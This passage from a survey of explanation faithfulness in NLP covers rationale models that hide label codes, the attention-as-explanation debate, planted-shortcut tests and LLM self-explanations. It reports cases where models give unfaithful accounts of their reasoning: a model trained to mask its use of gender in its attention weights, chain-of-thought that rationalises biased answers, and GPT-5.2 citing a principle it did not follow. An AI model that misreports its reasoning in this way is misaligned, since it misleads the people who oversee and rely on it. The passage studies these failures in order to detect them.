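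REAL-X can still hide context when its explanations must be short. Puli and colleagues tested it on a simulated task in which one input determines which of two others affects the label. With room for only one input, it selected the relevant one of the two and omitted the input that made it relevant in at least 80% of cases. A strict length limit can therefore cause encoding even when the predictor hasn't learned a code.

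Other researchers train the predictor against an attacker. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) adds a second selector that picks features to make the predictor choose the wrong class. Liu and colleagues use a similar attacker. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and flip the prediction. They then train the predictor to treat whatever the attacker picks as uninformative.

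After this training, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, roughly chance. Agreement with human annotators improved in all nine beer settings tested. For beer appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. But the method targets patterns that have no connection to the label in the original data. "Disappointed" is connected to the label, so the method could miss a selector that relies on "Iran" but selects "disappointed".

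Zheng and colleagues would prefer a selector that people can understand, one that collects evidence for every label and leaves the decision to the predictor, though they don't build one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a selector that summarises the text without access to the task, but they say this is hard to achieve and that no model at the time did this.

### Detecting a code after training

Another option is to leave training alone and test the rationales for encoding, but the evaluator has to be chosen carefully. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that a new model trained on the altered inputs can learn the code too, and will then give the encoding explanation a high score.

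EVAL-X avoids this by training on random selections. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. But a short explanation often can't reach that score, and below it an encoding explanation may beat a non-encoding one. Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ measures how much the choice of words reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. With a large enough $\alpha$, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, EVAL-X scored two encoding explanations at −0.41 each and a non-encoding explanation, which always showed the same part of the picture, at −0.61. STRIPE-X scored the two encoding explanations at −1.30 and −0.87, below the non-encoding one, which stayed at −0.61.

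The proof assumes exact probabilities, but trained models have to estimate them, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can give misleading scores. Researchers are also still finding new situations in which encoding occurs. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can leak information through their selections when the label depends only on whether a feature is positive or negative.

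Even a rationale that passes the test may not explain how the model reached its answer. Puli and colleagues give the example of a question about who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting the date and the event shows which words matter, but not that the model had to add three years and recall a winner.

### Giving the reasons afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose stating openly that the prediction comes before the rationale. In their *predict-select-verify* scheme, a classifier first labels the full text. A selector then picks words that support the label, and the program checks that the same classifier gives the same label from those words alone. The check rejects "slow" as a rationale for a positive review, since "slow" alone scores −1. The selector can't manipulate the decision, because the classifier has already made it.

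From this, the reader learns only that the selected words support the label, not that the classifier relied on them. The rationale could still be "disappointed" even if the classifier relied on "Iran". Zheng and colleagues also object that the check relies on out-of-distribution inputs, though Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by including such inputs in training.

### Is an unexplained selection still worth having?

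Zheng and colleagues argue that if we can't understand why the selector chose a rationale, accepting it at face value is no different from accepting a black box's prediction. They would therefore reject the defense, which a supporter of rationale models could still offer, that a selection is useful even if nobody knows why the selector made it. They compare rationales to the internal features that an image classifier passes to its last layer, which also condense the input but which nobody treats as an explanation.

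That goes a little too far, because a rationale can reveal a fault even if it can't show that a model is sound, as in Dai and Goebel's example of the hospital's name. A sensible-looking rationale is much weaker evidence in the model's favour, since a selector that chooses text on a bad basis can produce one too.

The selected text can also help people judge a case for themselves. People labeled 92% of 100 movie reviews correctly when Jain and colleagues showed them only the passages FRESH selected. With random passages of the same length, they labeled 84% correctly, so much of the benefit came from seeing any 30% of the review. On questions about a text, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones.

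Very short rationales are less useful for checking how a model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that give a positive label to a long, mixed review of a book holder. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights a summary of the review's good and bad points. The single word is easier to read, but it doesn't let a customer check whether the model ignored a complaint about the price.

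## How do faithful explanations differ from merely plausible ones, and how can one tell?

A customer who sees "great" highlighted in a positive review will probably find the explanation convincing, even if the classifier relied on an actor's name instead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse two properties of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

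*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, uses two extreme cases to show that faithfulness and plausibility can each occur without the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it convincing or even readable. A program could instead ask readers which words they would base their own decision on and return their answer as the model's explanation. The readers would find it entirely plausible, though it would have nothing to do with the model.

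Jacovi and Goldberg are most worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation mentions earlier convictions but the prediction depended mostly on the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge is misled. Without any explanation, the judge would at least know that the reasons were unknown. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, likewise warn that an unfaithful explanation in law can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled.

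Implausible explanations are hard to interpret too. If an explanation highlights "the" and "a" in a film review instead of "great", the model may depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data, or it may depend on "great" and the explanation may be wrong. Lyu and colleagues point out that the highlights alone don't show which is true. A developer would have to fix the model in the first case and replace the explanation method in the second.

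### Why human judgement can't settle it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People don't know how the model reached its prediction, and if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility.

Agreement with human annotators, such as the precision figures for the beer reviews, measures plausibility too.

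Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human "gold" labels, the ones people consider correct, out of these tests, because an explanation method should work just as well on wrong predictions as on right ones. If a classifier calls "slow but truly great" negative because the review also contains an actor's name, the faithful explanation is the name. A test that scores words by how well they support the correct label would rank "great" higher, even though it counts against the label the model gave.

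They apply the same standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. They think this interpretability should be tested like any other claim, and the hidden codes in rationale models are a good reason to agree.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers can't use human opinion to judge faithfulness, so they have to infer it from how models and explanations behave. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe but do not defend.

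The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. The assumption also supports tests of how well an explanation predicts the model's output. If the explanation is itself a small program, such as a decision tree, researchers can run it and count how often its labels match the model's. Otherwise, they can show people the text and the explanation and ask them to guess the model's label.

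But two systems can produce identical outputs through different reasoning. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by very different procedures. Similarly, a table listing the toy classifier's output for every possible review would give the same labels without using any weights. An explanation that mentioned a weight of +2 for "great" would therefore be true of the classifier but not of the table.

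Another weakness of guessing tests is that an explanation can give away the label. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" in a written explanation is a strong hint. An explanation could even just state the label, and everyone would guess correctly.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers therefore test stability by changing a text slightly and, if the prediction stays the same, checking whether the explanation does too. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they replaced "story" with "narrative" and found that the rationale changed.

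Lyu and colleagues don't recommend stability as a measure of faithfulness, although they think stable explanations may be easier for people to understand. They give the example of two photos of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model might recognise the cat by its body shape in one photo and by its ears in the other, with the same confidence in both, so faithful explanations of the two predictions would differ. Stability is also harder to test on text than on images. A tiny change to a photo can be invisible, but any change to a word is visible, and two near-synonyms may have quite different representations inside the model.

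The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores depend on this assumption because it justifies deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. It holds exactly for the toy classifier, which adds up weights, but fails for "not bad", where "bad" supports a positive label only because "not" comes before it. Deleting words also creates the unfamiliar inputs that make sufficiency scores hard to interpret.

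Lyu and colleagues add that such a test uses the effect of deleting a word as the true measure of its importance, but measuring that effect is itself an explanation method. The test will therefore tend to favour methods that resemble it, whether or not they are more faithful.

The tests are therefore better at raising doubts about faithfulness than at establishing it. Lyu and colleagues recommend using more than one test, because many check only a necessary condition for faithfulness.

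### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerns attention, the word weights in one of the models that Lei and colleagues compared with theirs. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on position $t$ (the weights add up to 1), $h_t$ the network's representation of the word there, and $\theta$ the parameters of the last step, a two-way prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

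Since attention weights are part of the model, many researchers displayed them over the text as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified, mainly with recurrent networks that process a text in both directions. They reasoned that if attention were faithful, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

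One of the other measures was the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. Jain and Wallace compared the two rankings of words with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 on film reviews, but on newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average was about 0.65 on both datasets.

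Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, most of the original weight was on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The new weights were mostly on "was", and the output was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

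The toy review shows how this can happen. Suppose a simple network processes each word separately, and the values of $\theta \cdot h_t$ for "slow but truly great" are −1, 0, 0.5 and 2. Putting all the attention on "great" gives a score of 2, while putting it all on "slow" gives −1. A recurrent network can instead spread information from the whole review to every position. If the value at all four positions is 1.5, every set of attention weights gives a score of 1.5, and highlighting "but" is as good as highlighting "great". Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing is the cause.

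One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the attention often changed positive predictions, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but not the argument from altered weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and set the weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so they had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and it isn't surprising that they found alternatives. They hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

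Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand for a unique explanation, since attention may provide one explanation among several. This is a fair point, because a single beer review can contain several separate sets of words that are each sufficient for the prediction.

They proposed four tests of their own. First, they trained networks that had to give every word the same attention. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets (from an F1 of 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so changing the attention on those datasets could show little about whether attention explains predictions. Second, they trained the ordinary network several times from different random starting values to see how much attention varies without deliberate changes. It varied a lot for the negative diabetes cases, which made the altered weights seem less remarkable.

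For a third test, they trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words, which avoids the objection to setting weights by hand. The training succeeded. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and the average distance between the two models' attention weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

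Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, the simple network should benefit from them. The table shows its F1 score with weights from different sources:

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review excerpts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
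| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights were more useful than the imitating model's on every dataset except anaemia, so ordinary attention isn't arbitrary. This is evidence that the highly weighted words are informative about the label, but not that the original network relied on them, since a careful human reader could also supply useful weights.

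The exchange did not overturn the finding that models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true, faithful explanation in attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to the assumptions behind the tests. Jain and Wallace compared different explanations of the same decision, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on comparing whole models that behave alike. Each approach rests on an assumption that isn't true in general, so neither set of experiments could have settled the matter.

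Developers can also train a model to produce misleading attention weights. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Someone who inspected the weights might have concluded that the model was safe to deploy. Researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the weights to pick out sentences in a legal case. This seems reasonable for developers looking for clues about how their own model works, but much less so for an outsider checking a model for bias.

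### Tests with a known answer

A better way to test an explanation method is to use a model whose reasons the researchers planted themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with planted shortcuts in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They were concerned that common methods for scoring words contradict each other. In one film-review sentence, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it a middling score and two more gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on famous names wouldn't know what to conclude.

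To plant a shortcut, they invented tokens that didn't occur anywhere in the data and inserted them into copies of real texts. In the simplest version, one token always goes with label 0 and another with label 1. In a harder version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, both tokens occur and their order determines the label. (Real classifiers can learn similar combinations. Some BERT models largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10", although "3" alone would tell them nothing.)

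The inserted tokens determined the label of each copy, regardless of the original text. The researchers added these copies to the ordinary training data, making it 20% larger, and trained BERT and a recurrent network on the combined data. To confirm that the models had learned the rule, they tested them on new texts with planted tokens. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on ordinary data were 50% accurate, no better than chance. The predictions must therefore have depended on the tokens, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

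Some of the most popular methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, at least in some configurations. One method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small choices, such as whether to explain the final probability or the score before the sigmoid, could change the results a lot. Developers therefore can't rely on a method's reputation, and may need to test the exact version they plan to use on the kind of shortcut they are worried about.

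The opposite approach is to destroy what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replace a trained network's weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. A program that highlights every adjective would fail this test, because it would mark "slow" and "great" in the toy review whether the weight of "great" was +2 or −7. In another version, researchers train a second model on data with shuffled labels and compare its explanations with the original model's.

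Some methods that people use have failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods for highlighting parts of an image, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose results didn't depend on the model's parameters or its training data, even though both methods had done well on other measures. Šekrst and Geld cite this work to support a general requirement that a check of an explanation must be able to refute it.

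Passing these tests doesn't prove that a method is faithful either. Its explanations can change when the model's weights change and still point to the wrong words. It can also find a planted token that completely determines the label but fail on an ordinary review, where the evidence is spread over many sentences. Bastings and colleagues studied only shortcuts made of particular words, partly because highlights are poorly suited to showing anything more abstract, such as a grammatical rule.

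### An unfaithful explanation that helps

Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a thought experiment. In it, a classifier's explanations highlight random content words when its label is right and random punctuation marks when its label is wrong. Users will trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the ones with highlighted punctuation. They will make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier produced its labels.

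The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations will help users in this way whenever their plausibility correlates with the correctness of predictions. A similar correlation may arise by accident. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares language models' written explanations with evidence from simple linear classifiers, and reports systematic differences between explanations for right and wrong labels.

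The imaginary system is useful only for deciding which predictions to accept. A developer who used it to find out why the classifier makes mistakes would waste time investigating commas, and a judge would get false reasons for a decision about someone's freedom. The system also needs some information about when its labels are wrong. Showing that information as a confidence score would be simpler and would help users in the same way without giving them false beliefs about the model.

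### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that in most research on the subject, someone proposes an explanation method and someone else finds a case where it is unfaithful. They expect this to continue forever, and call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation is simpler than the process it describes. It therefore loses information, and on some inputs it will differ from the model's actual reasoning.

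This argument goes a little too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. It can be true that a predictor received only the words "truly great", even if that leaves out much of how it reached its prediction. But the argument seems right for explanations that are supposed to represent all the reasoning.

They suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers can judge whether a method is faithful enough for a particular use. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also be reliable only for some groups of similar texts, or even only for single texts, in which case a program could offer explanations just for those.

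Measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a common scale, though, and the existing tests don't provide one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, which compares word scores with how the output changes when the input changes, can disagree with both.

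This can't happen with the toy classifier, because the score of the rationale and the score of the remaining words always add up to 1.5, so a rationale that does better on one measure also does better on the other. It can happen when words interact. Suppose a network has learned that "but" makes the words before it less important, and gives "slow but great, superb" a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that "great" alone gets 0.9 and "but" alone gets 0.5, which makes "great" the more sufficient rationale. Deleting "great" changes nothing, because "superb" is still there. Deleting "but" might lower the probability to 0.7, since "slow" now counts fully, and "but" would then score higher on comprehensiveness.

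Shanklin and colleagues think none of the measures need be mistaken, because "accurately representing the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, such as which changes to the input to consider. In their view, the purpose of the explanation has to justify those choices. They discuss American lenders, who must by law give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. The legal setting justifies some choices about how to test those reasons and leaves others open.

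Faithfulness tests also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that process documents, found moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness measure and several others, but two measures didn't correlate with any of the rest. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two tests of language models' written explanations disagreed in 48% of cases on one dataset. A single faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which test produced it and why that test suits the purpose.

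Even a suitable faithfulness score may not measure what matters to a judge. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a classifier of human-rights cases with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The penalty made the classifier's explanations less sufficient in all five training runs, but it didn't shrink the differences in how the classifier treated demographic groups. A version of the penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect on sufficiency, so the effect was not specific to stereotypes. They conclude that people who care about fairness should measure it directly.

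### When plausibility is worth having

Making explanations more faithful sometimes makes them less plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer passages. Pairs of passages did best on most measures, but comprehensiveness traded off against agreement with human annotators. Faithfulness and plausibility don't always conflict, however. *LExT* (2025) tested written answers to medical questions and found that some language models scored well on both, while others scored badly on both.

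One way to make explanations both faithful and plausible is to change the model instead of the explanation. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, train classifiers on full texts and also on the passages that people marked as reasons for the label. Training rewards the classifier for responding more strongly to those passages than to random words from the same text. They keep the explanation method out of training so that the classifier can't learn to produce plausible explanations while ignoring the marked passages. The explanations became considerably more plausible, usually with little loss of accuracy. Giving the marked passages more weight is expected to reduce accuracy further, so the developer has to choose a balance.

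Intrinsic trust, as Jacovi, Marasović and their co-authors use the term, depends on an explanation being both faithful and plausible. The user can judge from an explanation whether the model's reasons look sensible only if it is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation doesn't show the model's actual reasons.

Plausible highlights can also be useful to people who don't care how the model works. Bastings and colleagues mention text annotation, where highlights can help a person label a document. Similarly, a moderator may only want to find the insulting sentence in a long comment, whatever the classifier based its label on.

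## When a language model explains its own label, is the explanation faithful?

Developers can now classify text without training a separate classifier for each task. They describe the task to a general language model, give it a text and ask for a label. They can also ask the model to explain the label, and it will produce a fluent explanation, which researchers call a *self-explanation*.

Suppose a language model labels "slow but truly great" positive and writes, "The film is slow, but the word 'but' shows that the praise is the real verdict." Many readers would prefer this to a highlighted "truly great", because it deals with the complaint as well as the praise. But if the model works like the toy classifier, in which "but" has a weight of 0, the part of the explanation about "but" is false.

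Unlike the rationale from a rationale model, a written reason can contain words that aren't in the review and leave out the ones that decided the label. It also doesn't have to be sufficient to predict the label.

The model can write its reason before or after the label. Reasoning written before the label is called a *chain of thought*, and it can influence the label. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning is *causally* faithful if the label depends on it, and *explanatorily* faithful if it accurately describes how the model decided. A reason written after the label can't have caused it but may still describe the decision accurately.

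There is some reason to expect language models to explain their own labels faithfully. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that earlier systems often used a separate model to write explanations, and that model had almost no information about the classifier. A language model uses the same weights for the label and the explanation, so in principle the explanation can draw on whatever produced the label. But they also mention that a model that imitates people well, both in labeling texts and in explaining labels, could give accurate explanations without having any information about itself.

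### Changing the text and checking the reason

An early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), used hidden cues to bias models towards particular answers. The models' step-by-step explanations could leave out the cues and rationalise the wrong answers. In a sentiment task, the cue could be a remark in the prompt that a famous critic thought the review was negative. If the remark flips the label but the model's explanation mentions only the film's pace, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the remark.

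This kind of test is less informative for newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such cues now influence models less often, and when a model ignores a cue, researchers can't see whether its explanation would have mentioned using it.

Siegel and colleagues use a test that Atanasova and others introduced in 2023. They record the model's label for a text, then insert a random adjective or adverb into the text. In a fresh session, they ask the model for a new label and a reason. If the label has changed, they check whether the reason contains the inserted word.

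In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. At first the model gave this a probability near zero and explained that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the probability rose to 94%. The model now explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish". A person would probably never suspect that word, so researchers have to find influential words by experiment.

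If an explanation omits an influential word, that is good evidence that it is incomplete. Mentioning the word is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the model may just be quoting the text. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time, which includes every influential word.

To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues also count how often the reasons mention inserted words that did *not* change the label. Let $a$ be the share of label-changing words that the reasons mention, $b$ the share of harmless words that they mention, and $k$ the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of harmless ones. The correlation between changing the label and being mentioned is then

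$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(a-b)}{\sqrt{(ak+b)\,\big((1-a)k+1-b\big)}}$$

A model that repeats everything no longer scores well, because $a$ and $b$ are both 1. But this measure strongly favours short explanations when few insertions matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's label. At that rate, brief reasons that mention 50% of the influential words and 5% of the harmless ones would have a correlation of 0.23. Longer reasons that mention 90% and 40% would have a correlation of only 0.12, although the gap is 50 points rather than 45.

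Siegel and colleagues therefore ask the model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and combine the results into a score called F-AUROC. The score is 1 if the words mentioned in the explanations can be used to separate the words that mattered from those that didn't perfectly, and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

They tested 75 models on three tasks, including SNLI's sentence pairs. Within each model family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. But these were common-sense tasks, in which people would usually accept the real reason for a correct answer, so there is no need for an explanation to leave it out. The results may not apply to a classifier that relies on something like a person's ethnicity.

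### Removing the words that the model cites

Madsen and colleagues ask the model to list the words it needs to determine the sentiment. They replace those words with "[REDACTED]", open a new session, and ask the model to classify the redacted text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. If the model still gives the original label, the list fails the test.

A model that works like the toy classifier passes if it cites "great" but fails if it cites "truly", because the label stays positive without "truly". The test measures necessity, so it is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency.

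The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The largest Llama 2 model did well on sentence pairs and on simple questions about stories, but not on film reviews. The much smaller Mistral 7B was surprisingly good at citing the important words in reviews.

A failure doesn't always mean the cited words were unimportant, because the rest of the review may also be sufficient for the label. A different prompt might have produced a better list, but a model could pass by citing every word. Madsen and colleagues left out texts that the models had labeled incorrectly, so their results don't cover the errors users may most want explained.

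In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made the test stricter by limiting each explanation to one word. They tested two versions of Tulu 2, an older model based on Llama 2, on tweets, sentence pairs and news articles. Removing the cited word changed the label in only 12–25% of cases.

The researchers also removed each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. On a sample of tweets, removing this word changed the smaller model's label only 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model had cited. Much of the failure to change the label therefore comes from the one-word limit, though the model still often chose the wrong word.

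Doi and colleagues then trained the models to cite the most influential word. On tweets, the smaller model's score rose from 12% to 30%. Scores rose in five of the six combinations of model and task, but the smaller model got worse on news articles. Training on correct labels alone didn't generally help. The improvement carried over to other kinds of explanation. For example, training a model to name influential words could make it better at editing a text to reverse its own label. This suggests that models can learn something general about what affects their predictions, although the training examples were only likely to be faithful.

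### Asking the model to reverse its own label

A model can also explain a label by showing what would have changed it. In Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ten models labeled film reviews and sentence pairs, and then made small edits that were supposed to reverse their own labels. The researchers gave each edited text back to the model to see whether the label had changed. The table shows the success rates, averaged over three ways of prompting:

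| Model family | Size, smallest to largest | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 to 70 billion parameters | 4% to 89% | 20% to 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 12% to 87% | 51% to 94% |

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), found success rates of at least 94% on sentiment for two models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so model size isn't the only factor.

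A successful edit shows that the model can predict its own label for a slightly different text, but not why it gave the original text its label. Changing "great" to "awful" would make almost any sentiment classifier's output less positive, including that of a classifier that had labelled the original review positive mainly because of an actor's name.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the important words before editing them. The edits then usually stayed closer to the original text and more often changed passages that people had marked as evidence. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of such edits in film reviews rose from 43% to 60%, but the share that reversed the model's label fell from 92% to 82%. Some other models reversed their labels more often (an 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 80% to 94%). The effect on faithfulness was therefore mixed,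 and a prompt can evidently make explanations look more human without making them more accurate.

### Altering the written reasoning

If the model writes its reasoning first, researchers can change that reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and others did this with arithmetic, for instance changing "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6". For the film review, one could replace "the praise is the real verdict" with "the complaint is the real verdict" and let the model continue from there. One could also delete the reasoning and ask for the label directly.

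If the label changes after the written reasoning is altered, the model can use that reasoning, which therefore passes one test of causal faithfulness. An unchanged label may mean that the model didn't need the reasoning, but it is hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues warn that a model may treat an inserted falsehood as a typing error, or behave oddly because the altered text is unlike anything it would write.

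Even if altering the reasoning clearly changes the label, the reasoning may be incomplete. Suppose a bias against an actor leads the model to write that the film's slowness is the real verdict. Altering that sentence would change the label, but the reader would never learn about the bias, just as a rationale can hide the selector's real grounds.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another approach is to test whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne and colleagues did this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned tables of data into short descriptions, for instance of a patient who may have heart disease, and had each model give a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a second question that differed in at most two details, once without the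 explanation and once with it.

If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. In the experiment, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average. This is probably the best evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model behaves.

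It is less clear how much of that information comes from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. On average within each model family, the models' own explanations removed 30–36% of the errors and the replacements removed 28–33%. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

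Some explanations also misled the predictors. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The false claim about "but" in the film review could similarly lead a reader to expect a negative label for "slow, truly great", although a model that works like the toy classifier would still label it positive.

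Inconsistent answers account for some of the remaining errors. One Qwen model's explanations removed 36% of the errors, but even knowing its most likely answer to every question would have removed only 78%. The gain from explanations also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

A model's explanations may help people predict its answers less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped much more when language models made the predictions, and it made little difference whether GPT-4 and two other models had written them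 before or after answering.

### Evidence cited for right and wrong labels

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* looks at which words a model cites when its label is right and when it is wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, labeled 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. It also wrote a reason for each label. For comparison, a simple linear classifier identified up to five words or word pairs in each text that counted most for a label and up to five that counted most against it. The table shows the average share of each group that appeared in DeepSeek's reasons:

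| Task | Supporting words, right label | Supporting words, wrong label | Opposing words, right label | Opposing words, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| News articles | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Short descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |

According to the detailed description of the method, evidence counts as "supporting" if it supports the linear classifier's label, which can differ from DeepSeek's. Suppose DeepSeek wrongly labels "slow but truly great" negative and cites "slow" as its reason. If the linear classifier labels the review positive, "slow" counts as opposing evidence, although it supports DeepSeek's own label. DeepSeek's apparent tendency to cite evidence against its wrong labels may therefore largely reflect a tendency to cite evidence for whichever label it chose.

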